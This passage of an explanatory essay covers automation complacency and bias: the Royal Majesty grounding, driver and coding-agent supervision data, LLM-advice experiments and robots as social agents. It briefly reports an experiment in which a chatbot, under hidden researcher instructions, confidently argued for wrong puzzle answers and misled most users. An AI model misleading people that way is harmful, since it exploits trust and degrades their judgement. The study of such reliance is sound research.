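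How often people checked does not fit well with the claim that presumptive trust ends monitoring. People who saw the successful video started with far more trust, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they checked or in how many lost the cat (64 per cent against 52). The study may have been too small to detect a moderate effect, but it gives more support to the idea that uneventful use reduces checking than to the idea that initial trust reduces it.

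Even the fall in checking may have been due to boredom, because the researchers deliberately made the car journey dull. Participants also had no real cat at risk, although most said that they had behaved much as they would in reality.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. Lee and See's review says the ship was off course for 24 hours. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), says the crew failed to notice the problem for more than 34 hours, although the clock times in the report, from 12:52 on 9 June to 22:25 the next day, make it about 33 and a half.

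Less than an hour after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from speed and heading without correcting for wind or current. It gave a one-second series of chirps and showed the letters SOL and DR on a small screen. The autopilot could not recognise the change and kept steering by the estimates. Wind and sea slowly pushed the ship west, until it was about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was.

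The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the GPS display and overlooked the letters beside them, so the chart repeated the GPS error. This is very close to Bainbridge's warning about logs.

The ship also had a Loran-C receiver, which calculated the ship's position from radio stations on land, and the NTSB found no sign that it was faulty. The second officer regarded it as a backup in case the GPS failed, so he did not use it to check the GPS. The chief officer testified that he compared the two receivers twice on the afternoon of the accident and found them about a mile apart. His account is hard to reconcile with the size of the error, and the investigators concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking.

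The crew also relied on an alarm that could not detect this fault. On earlier voyages, the autopilot's position alarm had usually sounded when the GPS signal became erratic. The alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Once the GPS was also using dead reckoning, with the same speed and heading data, the two positions agreed and the alarm did not sound.

That evening the chief officer saw a buoy on the radar roughly when and where he expected the one at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When lookouts reported unexpected lights, and later blue and white water ahead, he took no action. By then he was showing automation bias as well as complacency, because he kept following the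 display after receiving contrary evidence.

Some of the crew's trust was earned. The navigation system had worked well for three and a half years, and the NTSB suggests that the officers may therefore have thought they didn't need a second source of position. But they had learned little in those years about whether they would notice if the antenna came loose. Like the porter's trust in the lift's emergency brake, their trust that they would get a clear warning was still presumptive. The second officer had less experience with the system than the others. The company had hired him less than six weeks earlier, and he had never before worked on a ship with such an integrated system.

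The NTSB blamed the officers' training and the design of the equipment as well as their trust in it. The GPS receiver was in the chart room, behind the main console, and the installer had not connected it to a louder external alarm. The crew had also left the depth alarm set to zero instead of the usual three metres. At three metres, it might have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. A more suspicious crew would probably have found the error without a louder alarm, but one would probably have alerted even this crew.

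### When less checking is not complacency

The engineering psychologist Neville Moray objected, with Toshiyuki Inagaki in 2000 and alone in 2003, that researchers were too quick to infer complacency from missed failures. An operator with several displays cannot look at all of them at once, so even one who divides attention perfectly will miss some faults. To show complacency, researchers need to work out how often the operator should look at each display and then show that the operator looked less often. Moray called monitoring at the optimal rate "eutactic" and pointed out that people can also check too often.

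The cost example shows why he was right. If the machine's error rate is 0.1 per cent, a user who never checks is doing the best she can. She will miss one error in every thousand cases, and an investigator who looks only at that case may call her complacent. If the true rate is 2 per cent, the same behaviour is complacent, although it looks the same to her.

Moray's objection weakens the evidence from the 1993 experiments, because a detection rate does not show how often people looked or how often they should have. But the objection does not explain the pattern of results. Participants with steadily poor automation had seven failures to catch in each block, while those with varying automation had an average of four and a half. Other things being equal, someone dividing attention optimally would have watched the steadily poor automation at least as closely as the varying automation, but participants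 monitored the varying automation better.

Parasuraman and Manzey accepted that complacency has to mean monitoring below some standard. Manzey had already used such a standard in an experiment with Elin Bahner and Anke-Dorothea Hüper, published in 2008. Participants used an automated aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system. The researchers worked out which readings a person would need to see to verify each diagnosis, and counted how many of them participants opened. Participants often acted on a diagnosis without opening all the readings needed to verify it. Counting opened readings measures monitoring much more directly than counting missed failures. But complete verification is not always optimal either, since checking the last few readings may not be worth the time.

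The imaginary cat that the robot fed could survive two and a half days without food, so a check every second day, or 3.5 a week, would always have saved it. Participants began close to that rate, at 3.2 checks a week, but fell to 2.3 by the third week. Whether that was complacent depends on how much they valued the cat over the jungle and how likely they should have thought a failure was.

The *Royal Majesty* is a clearer case. The officers went to the chart room every hour to plot the ship's position, and the Loran-C receiver was there too. Comparing its position with the GPS position would have taken very little time. With more than 1,500 people on board, even a small chance of a GPS fault justified the comparison, at least as the ship approached the shoals.

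Moray's standard is hardest to apply to a new machine, because nobody yet knows its error rate. A check can then be worth making for what it reveals about the machine, even if it is unlikely to catch an error. The optimal rate of checking is therefore higher at first than once the machine has a record. Presumptive trust reduces checking during this early period, when the user has the most to learn from it.

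### Drivers and coding agents

Partly automated cars steer and keep their distance from other traffic, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. A 2020 study by MIT's AgeLab and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, followed volunteers who drove such cars for a month. By the end of the month, drivers of a Volvo with automated lane-centring were more than twice as likely as at the beginning to show signs of disengagement, such as taking both hands off the wheel or using a phone.

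A 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety followed 14 people who drove a Tesla with its Autopilot system for a month. The car reminded drivers to pay attention and gave stronger warnings if they did not respond. Over time, drivers let fewer reminders escalate, but they also took their hands off the wheel again sooner after a reminder stopped. This suggests they had learned to satisfy the reminder system, which required less attention than safe driving does, and had not become better at monitoring.

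The monitoring loop predicts this decline over the first month. However, both studies were small, and they recorded what drivers did with their hands and eyes, not whether drivers missed hazards or how much they trusted the car. Some drivers may have learned when it was fairly safe to look away. Moray's objection is weaker on the road than in the laboratory, because a driver may have only a second or two to react and a missed error can be fatal.

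Users of coding agents also check less as they gain experience, but they intervene more. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, examined how users' supervision of its programming agent, Claude Code, changes with experience. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. That share exceeds 40 per cent among users with 750 sessions, according to the summary in Blockchain News. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupt the agent rises from about 5 per cent to about 9 per cent.

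In Anthropic's interpretation, experienced users stop reviewing every action and step in only when needed. If so, they still monitor the agent, but in a different way. This could be sensible, because someone who approves every file the agent opens may have little attention left to notice that it has misunderstood the task.

Less favourable explanations could also account for the figures. Users who have switched approvals off can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action and have to interrupt it instead, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, on which the agent goes wrong more often. People who found the agent unreliable may have given up before their 750th session, which would leave the more trusting users in the experienced group.

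It is also unclear how much of the change reflects trust. Anthropic notes that some users may just be adjusting the default settings to suit their preferences as they get to know the product. The approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so even the most experienced had used the agent for only about five months, and the data can't show how people supervise an agent after years without a serious failure.

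Approvals and interruptions don't show how many errors users miss. Interrupting 9 per cent of turns could be ample if 2 per cent contain a serious mistake and users interrupt the right ones, but it is too few if 20 per cent contain one. To find out which is the case, someone would have to review a random sample of the turns that users let through.

Asking for approval at every step does not guarantee monitoring either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, and argues that such review can become habitual. The company was defending its decision to make a mode with fewer approvals the default on several plans. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a careful user might approve nearly as many. A record of approvals does not show whether a user still reads the requests, just as the hourly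 positions on the *Royal Majesty*'s chart did not show whether anyone had checked the GPS.

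## Mindless reliance and deliberate deference

One person approves a coding agent's request without reading it, while another reads it, has doubts, and approves it because the agent is usually right. The first person relied on the agent mindlessly, from habit or inattention, without considering whether this request called for a check. The second deliberately deferred to it. Deference can also be a mistake, but telling the second person to pay attention will not fix it.

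### Mindlessness

Ellen Langer, whose work on first impressions of a device informed the 1993 flight-simulation experiments, used "mindlessness" to mean acting on a familiar pattern without noticing details that should make a difference. In 1978 she, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz published an experiment in which someone asked to go ahead of people using a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy and gave no reason, 60 per cent agreed. Adding "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, raised this to 93 per cent, about the same as claiming to be in a rush. For 20 pages, the empty reason made no difference, but claiming to be in a rush still helped. Apparently, people responded to anything that sounded like a reason when the request was small, but paid attention to what the reason was when agreeing meant a longer wait.

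In *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), the communication researchers Nass and Moon used Langer's idea to explain why people apply social rules to computers. In some experiments, people rated a computer's performance more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, as if being polite to it. In others, people applied gender stereotypes to computers with male or female voices, or thought programmes were better on a television set presented as a specialist than on one presented as a generalist.

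Nass and Moon argued that people know a computer is not a person and has no feelings to hurt, but that cues such as a voice trigger social habits before anyone considers whether they apply. They therefore rejected anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to a machine, as an explanation. The evidence that people act out of habit is weaker than the evidence that they treat computers socially, because someone who had deliberately been polite to a computer might be embarrassed to admit it.

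The television experiment is the most relevant to reliance. Calling a television set a specialist gives no information about the quality of a particular programme, but viewers thought better of the programme anyway, much as people give a machine presumptive trust because of its stated function. Politeness is less relevant, since someone can be polite to a computer and still check its calculations.

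### Automation bias

Automation bias means relying on a machine's cue, or the absence of one, when available evidence contradicts it. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied it with colleagues in the 1990s, distinguished errors of commission from errors of omission. A pilot makes an error of commission by shutting down a healthy engine in response to a system prompt, and an error of omission by failing to correct a drift in altitude shown on the altimeter because the system gave no alert.

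*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes the best-known demonstration of the bias, a simulated engine fire that Mosier and colleagues reported in 1992. An automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots using it, 75 per cent shut down that engine, despite cockpit indicators that contradicted the advice. Only 25 per cent of those using a traditional checklist made the same error. The difference of 50 percentage points is a better measure of the automation's effect than the 75 per cent, since some pilots would have shut down the wrong engine anyway. The figures do not show whether the pilots ignored the indicators or read them and believed the checklist instead.

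In later simulator work by Mosier's group, every pilot who received a false engine-fire message shut the engine down. In interviews, the same pilots said that they would not shut an engine down because of such a message alone and would reduce it to idle instead. This looks more like mindlessness, because the pilots had a sensible policy and did not apply it. But they may have just been telling the interviewer what they knew to be the correct procedure.

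A person shows automation bias only if contrary evidence was available. Jovchevski and colleagues sensibly require that someone with the expertise the job demands could have recognised the contradiction without unreasonable effort. They apply this standard to Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to list potential targets, whose users reportedly spent only seconds on some of them. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the users had no time to verify a target, the resulting killings were wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias.

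The same standard casts doubt on one of their own examples. In 2003, during the Iraq War, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The operators had followed the system's classification of the aircraft as threats, although they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. But the British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and a US Defense Science Board task force later noted that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It is not clear that the operators could have checked the system in time, and much of their trust was a presumption the army had taught them.

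### Evidence ignored and evidence overridden

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias by how people treat contrary evidence. In the weak form, people never consult it, while in the strong form, they consider it and follow the machine anyway.

An experiment that Lyell and colleagues published in 2017 illustrates weak bias. They asked 120 final-year medical students to prescribe drugs using a simulated electronic system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice from the system increased errors of omission by 33.3 per cent and errors of commission by 65.8 per cent, compared with no advice. The students made errors of commission partly because they looked up less of the information they could have used to check the advice.

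For strong bias, Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without an AI system's help. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, they replaced their own assessment with a conflicting one from the AI. This improved 29 estimates and worsened 38. Time pressure did not make these harmful changes more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

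Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 harmful changes as automation bias, a rate of about 7 per cent. As with over-reliance, judging by outcome means that whether a change counts as bias depends partly on luck. It is more informative to consider all 67 changes together. They did slightly more harm than good, so the experts were not good at telling when to defer, although 67 cases are too few to establish how bad they were.

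Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) provide clearer evidence that people override their own judgement. Participants in their experiment judged from another player's record whether that player would cooperate, then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6 per cent of the control group cooperated anyway, compared with 44 per cent of those given advice to cooperate that the researchers had labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. Inattention cannot easily explain the change, because the participants had considered the evidence and formed a view. They seem to have deferred out of presumptive trust, since the label alone was enough.

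People can also look at evidence without taking it in. A pilot might glance at a temperature gauge that reads normal and not register that it contradicts the fire warning. Parasuraman and Manzey noted in 2010 that there was little evidence on whether people who make errors of commission give contrary information too little weight or hardly process it. Experiments can best identify deference by recording a person's own judgement before the machine's advice arrives, and can best identify inattention by recording which information the person opens. Many of the best-known experiments record only the final answer.

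### Saving effort or trusting too much

Mosier and Skitka explain automation bias as a way to save effort. Psychologists call people "cognitive misers" because they tend to think no harder than they have to, and a machine's cue is a convenient substitute for looking things up. On this account, people can rely on a machine without believing that it is better than they are. Parasuraman and Manzey instead trace both automation bias and complacency to overtrust.

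If people are mainly saving effort, they should err more when checking is hard and less when they have a reason to try. Both seem to be true. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer more as an AI's output becomes harder to verify. Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer errors of both omission and commission when they were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. In a 2000 study, they also found only a weak relationship between making errors of commission and believing that computers make better decisions.

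However, in earlier work by Skitka and colleagues, where all the relevant data were easy to get, that belief strongly predicted whether people followed a computer's recommendation against the evidence. The researchers concluded that attention and effort matter more when information is hard to get, which implies that beliefs about the machine matter most when the evidence is easy to get.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The radiologists could see the evidence for themselves, but when the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and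 from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

The radiologists did not have to search for the contrary evidence, because the mammogram was in front of them. That favours overtrust as the explanation, though accepting a suggestion can still save the effort of interpreting a mammogram. Their trust was not entirely presumptive, because the researchers had given them a misleading record from which it was reasonable to draw a favourable conclusion. A system that is right 95 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of getting its first ten suggestions right, compared with 3 per cent for a system that is right 70 per cent of the time.

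The two explanations are more compatible than they seem. Tossing a coin would save more effort than reading a machine's advice, but radiologists don't rate mammograms that way. People accept a shortcut when they think it will usually give the right answer, so relying on a machine to save effort requires some trust in it. Presumptive trust can meet that requirement from the first day. The effort of checking then helps determine whether the person checks.

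### Faulty advice from language models

Language models make this problem harder to study because their answers come with reasons that can sound good even when the answer is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each doctor received six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers inserted clinically significant errors into some of ChatGPT's recommendations for one group, while the other group received recommendations without errors.

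About 70 per cent of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Those who received the flawed advice scored about 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning. Part of that gap may exist because the comparison group received correct advice, which could have raised its scores. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. The scores also don't show whether doctors overlooked the errors or noticed a conflict and sided with ChatGPT.

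In another study from 2025, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of how they used it. People who were more confident that the AI could do a task reported less critical thinking about it, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more.

This fits the idea that trust reduces checking, but the survey does not establish that it does. People may be most confident in AI on simple tasks, such as rewording an email, which need little critical thinking anyway. The respondents were also describing their own thinking from memory, and people who rely on a machine mindlessly are not well placed to report it. The survey shows how much scrutiny people think they give, but it does not show how many errors they let through.

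Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over a specific task as part of their own reasoning, as when they use a calculator. Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants, used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10.

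In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, also based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and argue confidently for the tempting wrong answer to others. People working alone got 45.8 per cent right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when it had the correct answer and 31.5 per cent when it had the wrong one. These figures include puzzles on which they did not consult it. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7 per cent of its correct answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. They were also more confident than people working alone, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

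The 79.8 per cent overstates how often people gave up a better judgement of their own. If people who consulted the chatbot would otherwise have done as well as people working alone, they would have got about 54 out of 100 puzzles wrong without help, often with the same tempting answer that the chatbot defended. With its wrong advice, they got at least 80 wrong. On this rough estimate, the advice added about 26 errors, and people would have made many of the others anyway. The true increase may be smaller, since people who did worse on an intelligence test tended to consult the chatbot somewhat more.

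Shaw and Nave count it as surrender whenever a participant gave the same wrong answer as the chatbot, and as offloading whenever a participant successfully corrected it. By this measure, 73.2 per cent of the consultations in which the chatbot was wrong ended in surrender. But the measure doesn't take into account how people reached their answers. Someone who works on the bat-and-ball puzzle for two minutes, settles on the wrong answer of 10 cents and then finds that the chatbot gives the same answer would be counted as surrendering, even though they reached it on their own.

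The third experiment does more to separate inattention from deference. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, against 20.0 per cent in the control group. So without the money and feedback, at least some people accepted errors they could have caught. The money gave participants a reason to try harder, and the feedback showed them that the chatbot made mistakes. Since the same people received both, the experiment cannot show whether the improvement came from more effort or less trust.

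*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who received AI advice were less willing to admit they did not know an answer, even when the researchers rewarded accuracy. The study suggests that the stakes help determine whether people let advice replace their judgement, as they did at the photocopier. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI would almost always be wrong, and did not measure whether people tried to verify its answers.

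### Negligence and surrendered judgement

Jovchevski and colleagues see a different moral failing in each form of automation bias. Weak bias can be negligence, because a person whose job is to check, and who could easily have done so, exposes others to avoidable harm by not checking. Strong bias is a failure to exercise one's own judgement.

Jovchevski and colleagues imagine a radiologist who sees that a lung nodule has irregular, spiky edges and knows that the patient has smoked heavily. Both are established warning signs, and she thinks the nodule is probably not benign. Her software classifies it as benign, and she discharges the patient because she thinks the software knows better. They argue that she owes the patient a decision she can justify by the facts of the case, and that it is not enough for the software to be usually right. They find such an error more troubling than the same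 error by a fully autonomous system, because the human was there to provide moral judgement.

The charge of negligence is convincing when checking takes little effort and an error would be serious, as on the *Royal Majesty*, but not when checking takes more effort than it saves or an employer leaves no time for it. Some deference has little to do with inattention or trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment software could predict behaviour, but preferred to use it because it reduced their professional risk.

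A stronger objection to the charge of surrendered judgement is that a machine's being usually right is itself evidence about the case at hand, just as a reliable forecast of rain is evidence that it will rain today. If the software has already analysed the edges of the nodule, its verdict takes them into account, and the radiologist may be wrong to count them as a reason against it. But if the software analyses only the scan, the patient's smoking may still be a reason to depart from its verdict. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a machine clearly outperforms people on a task they can't verify. Shaw and Nave likewise say that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational.

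Jovchevski and colleagues reply with the example of a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. The software labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that its data contain too few people with irregular incomes, but he defers because it has generally been accurate. This is bad deference because he ignores a specific reason to doubt the software in this case. The example does not show that he would be wrong to defer if he had no such reason.

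### When to override a better machine

Take a yes-or-no question that a doctor answers correctly 80 per cent of the time and a machine answers correctly 95 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, 1,000 cases divide up as follows:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 760 | 40 |
| Doctor wrong | 190 | 10 |

The doctor and the machine disagree in 230 cases, and the machine is right in 190 of them, or 83 per cent. If the doctor knows nothing else about a case, she should follow the machine.

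This holds even if their errors are not independent. The machine gets 150 more cases right than the doctor, so it must be right in 150 more of their disagreements. If the doctor were right in all 50 cases the machine got wrong, she would still be wrong in the other 200 cases where they disagreed.

She usually does know something else. Her 80 per cent is an average, and some cases are easier than others. Let *q* be her chance of being right in a particular case before she sees the machine's answer, and *m* the machine's chance. If their errors are independent and they disagree, the odds that she is right rather than the machine are *q*(1 − *m*) to *m*(1 − *q*), so she should override it when *q* is greater than *m*.

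Suppose she feels sure in half of her 1,000 cases, and is right in 98 per cent of those and 62 per cent of the rest. If she overrides the machine only when she feels sure, she gets 490 of the 500 sure cases right, and the machine gets 475 of the other 500 right. The total is 965, compared with 950 for the machine alone and 800 for her alone.

The policy works only if her feeling of certainty is accurate. If she is right in 90 per cent of the cases where she feels sure and 70 per cent of the rest, her average is still 80 per cent, but the policy now gives 450 + 475 = 925 correct answers, fewer than always following the machine would give.

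The software's 95 per cent is an average too. Suppose one loan applicant in ten has an irregular income, and the software judges only 60 per cent of these applicants correctly. An officer who judges 80 per cent of them correctly should trust himself in those cases and the software in the rest. He would then get 970 of 1,000 cases right, compared with 950 for the software alone. His knowledge of the gap in the data therefore matters, even though he isn't confident about the applicant.

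A person can also be justified in overriding a machine that is probably right if wrongly trusting it would be much worse than wrongly overriding it. Suppose wrongly discharging the radiologist's patient is 20 times as bad as ordering an unnecessary follow-up. The radiologist should order the follow-up whenever the chance of cancer is above 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. If there is a 17 per cent chance that she is right and the software is wrong, she can think the software is probably right and still order the follow-up. For a rare cancer, the chance might be below 5 per cent, because most suspicions would be false alarms.

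By this standard, many of Shaw and Nave's participants may have deferred rationally at first. People who could solve fewer than half the puzzles alone had good reason to follow a chatbot that they expected to do much better. The case is weaker for those who received money and feedback. They solved 64.2 per cent of puzzles without the chatbot, which was right only about half the time. They still followed 57.7 per cent of its wrong answers, although with only seven puzzles they had little chance to learn how unreliable it was.

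People can also defer too little. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some doctors access to a language model and others only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 doctors' median scores were 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. On these cases, the doctors would probably have done better by deferring more. But the cases were written summaries, and a model that does well on them may do worse with a real patient whose history nobody has yet organised.

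Defending deference on grounds of accuracy also requires evidence that the machine is accurate at the task. The doctor in the example knew that the machine was right 95 per cent of the time. Someone who merely presumes this may be deferring to a machine that is right 70 per cent of the time, in which case they should override it in most disagreements. The participants in Klingbeil and colleagues' study changed their minds because of a label, so they cannot use this defence.

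Even well-founded deference creates a problem when an institution counts on a person as a safeguard. A doctor who always follows the machine gets 950 cases in 1,000 right, as many as the machine would without her. That may be the best she can do, but the hospital and the patient then learn nothing from her signature that they could not learn from the machine's output. If they take it for a second opinion, they will wrongly think an independent judgement protects the patient. Jovchevski and colleagues' charge is strongest here, even if each of her decisions to defer was rational.

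## What it means to treat a robot as an embodied agent

Most of the machines described so far were equipment or software. A robot that moves around a room can seem more like a colleague, and people might question a colleague more readily than an autopilot. Testing that idea requires separating the features that the phrase "embodied agent" combines, because a machine can have some without the others.

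### Bodies, goals and human features

Embodiment means having a physical body in the user's space. Agency here means appearing to act on goals. Humanlikeness comes from design features such as a face, hands or a human voice. Anthropomorphism occurs when observers infer that a machine has human traits or mental states, whatever it looks like.

A robot vacuum cleaner has a body but looks nothing like a person. It appears to pursue a goal, especially if it maps the room and cleans in straight lines instead of wandering until it hits something. Owners differ in how much they anthropomorphise it. *Perspectives on agency* (Takayama, 2011) mentions an owner who hesitated to send their Roomba, "Spot", for repair in case the company returned a different one. It also cites a study of 14 Roomba owners, half of whom formed no social relationship with the machine. They all owned similar machines, so the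 difference probably lay mostly in the owners.

A welding arm in a car factory has a body and a roughly human shape, with joints that engineers call the shoulder, elbow and wrist. But it gives little impression of having goals, because it repeats the same motion whatever anyone nearby does. Takayama describes experiments by the psychologist Susan Johnson with a fuzzy object the size of a beach ball that could move, beep and flash lights. People followed the direction of its "gaze" only if its behaviour had responded to somebody else's. Adults did so even though they denied that it was truly an agent.

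A voice assistant such as Alexa sounds human and appears to act on goals, but it has no body that moves or handles anything. The same assistant can answer through a loudspeaker in the room or on a phone. *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction* therefore counts purely digital systems as potential social agents.

A humanoid robot under remote control has a body and human features, but its apparent goals are the operator's. A visitor who learns about the operator may start treating the robot like a telephone. Takayama describes a colleague, Dallas, who lived more than 1,500 miles from the office and attended meetings through a less humanlike mobile robot. His co-workers called the robot "Dallasbot" and used it to interact with Dallas.

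Engineers can also vary these features separately. *The Design Space of Social Robots* (2018) argues that the capabilities a robot needs to be social are largely independent of those it needs to have a body. *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (2019) covers experiments with robots modelled on bears, cats, dogs and cars as well as people. If people rely differently on a talking humanoid and a silent machine, the cause could therefore be the voice, the face, the apparent goals or a combination of them.

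### In the moment and on reflection

Takayama distinguishes the agency people perceive in the moment from the agency they grant on reflection. In one of her examples, a robot called PR2 brings a bottle of beer to Jon, a developer who had helped write the delivery software. Jon knew exactly what kind of machine it was, but being handed a beer could still feel like being served by a waiter.

People can also perceive less agency in a machine while using it than they do on reflection. A surgeon operating with the remote-controlled da Vinci system may feel that its instruments are part of her body, although she regards it as a separate machine when she thinks about it. Takayama therefore places perceived agency on a scale. People, who seem to have needs and goals of their own, are at the top. Tools are in the middle, and things that users experience as part of themselves are at the bottom.

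Takayama studied how tools come to feel this way and found recurring themes that included reliability, predictability, consistency and familiarity. Similar qualities made automation hard to monitor in the 1993 flight-simulation experiments. A robot may therefore seem less like an agent the better it works. Resistance makes a robot seem more like an agent. In an experiment Takayama cites, people who played rock-paper-scissors against a robot made stronger claims about its mental states when it cheated.

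If people watch a robot more closely after it has cheated or disagreed with them, they may be responding to its apparent agency, or they may just have learned that it is unpredictable. To separate these explanations, researchers studying reliance would have to compare robots that are equally unpredictable but differ in how much they seem like agents.

The timing of researchers' questions also matters. A nurse may call a robot "just a machine" in a questionnaire but hesitate to interrupt it during a shift. Nass and Moon's idea of mindless social responses is one explanation for such a gap. Takayama suggests that designers target in-the-moment perceptions to change how people interact with a robot, and reflective ones to change how people talk about it afterwards. Discerning reliance, which varies with how likely the machine is to be right, doesn't fit neatly into this scheme because it often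 requires people to reflect on a machine while using it. Takayama mentions the philosopher Donald Schön's idea of "reflection-in-action", but she mostly discusses the two perspectives separately.

### Robots as depictions

Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, try to explain how people can interact with a robot as an agent while knowing that it is a machine. They argue that people treat a social robot much as they treat a puppet. A guest on Kermit the Frog's show can chat with the frog while knowing that he is fabric moved by a puppeteer.

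On their account, people can think of a robot as a base, a prop or a character. For Honda's humanoid Asimo, the base is the machinery of metal, plastic and sensors. The prop is the set of features meant to portray something, such as the shape of its arms. The character is the humanlike being that those features portray, who likes to kick footballs. "Asimo needs charging" is about the base, and "Asimo wants the ball" is about the character.

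Clark and Fischer describe three Danes meeting Smooth, a robot that serves water. When it said "Cheers!", one woman raised her glass and answered "Cheers", although the robot had no arms and could not drink. She then talked about it to her friends in Danish, a language it had not used. Doing this in front of a human waiter would have been rude. In Clark and Fischer's view, she had switched her attention from the character to the artefact within seconds.

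People do not always respond socially to robots. Clark and Fischer report that 97 per cent of participants in one study returned a humanoid's greeting, 78 per cent returned a greeting from the robot Smooth in a concert hall, and only 40 per cent returned one from a robotic wheelchair. They take this variation as evidence that social responses to robots are not fully automatic. The settings and participants also differed, so the figures do not show that a more humanlike design gets more replies.

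The main objection is that people treat robots as real agents, not pretend ones. Eng, Yam and Gray (2023), in *People treat social robots as real social agents*, compare a robot to an actor playing a werewolf in a haunted house. Visitors know beforehand that he is an actor, but this makes little difference when he chases them down a dark corridor. Eng and colleagues think that a robot's physical presence has a similar effect. They cite an experiment in which people apologised to or bargained with a robotic cat that pleaded not to be switched off, and another in which people went along with a robot that misjudged the length of a line.

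Clark and Fischer (2023), in *On depicting social agents*, reply that something people see as a real agent is not necessarily a real agent. This misses the point, because the dispute is about how people see robots, not what robots are. Their better reply is that people can feel real emotions about things they know are fictional. Clark sometimes shouts "Watch out!" at characters in crime films on television. The haunted house arguably supports this, since visitors scream at the werewolf but do not report him to the police. Even the people who apologised to the cat seem to have known it was a machine, since they told it that they had to switch it off.

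The line experiment is harder to explain as pretence, because giving a wrong answer is not an obvious part of any game. But it is weak evidence that people took the robot for a real agent, since pilots also deferred to the automated checklist, which had no body or character.

Good evidence shows that many people respond socially to robots in the moment, but it doesn't establish whether they are pretending. Researchers cannot settle this simply by asking them. Rueben (2023), in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, warns that people's reports of how they think about a robot may be incomplete or inaccurate.

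The character matters for reliance if it affects what people expect of the machinery. Someone can return a robot's greeting as a game and still doubt that it can find the right medicine. But Clark and Fischer cite research by Fischer in which people expected a robot to understand more complex instructions if it produced complex instructions itself. This expectation is about the machine's real abilities, and it may be wrong.

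Clark and Fischer also point out that people may see a robot as acting for somebody else, as a shop assistant acts for a shop. A customer who sees a robot this way has a reason to question its advice even if it is working properly, since the shop may profit from the more expensive product. But she can only use that reason if she knows who controls the robot, which may not be clear from its appearance.

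### Agency, mind and moral standing

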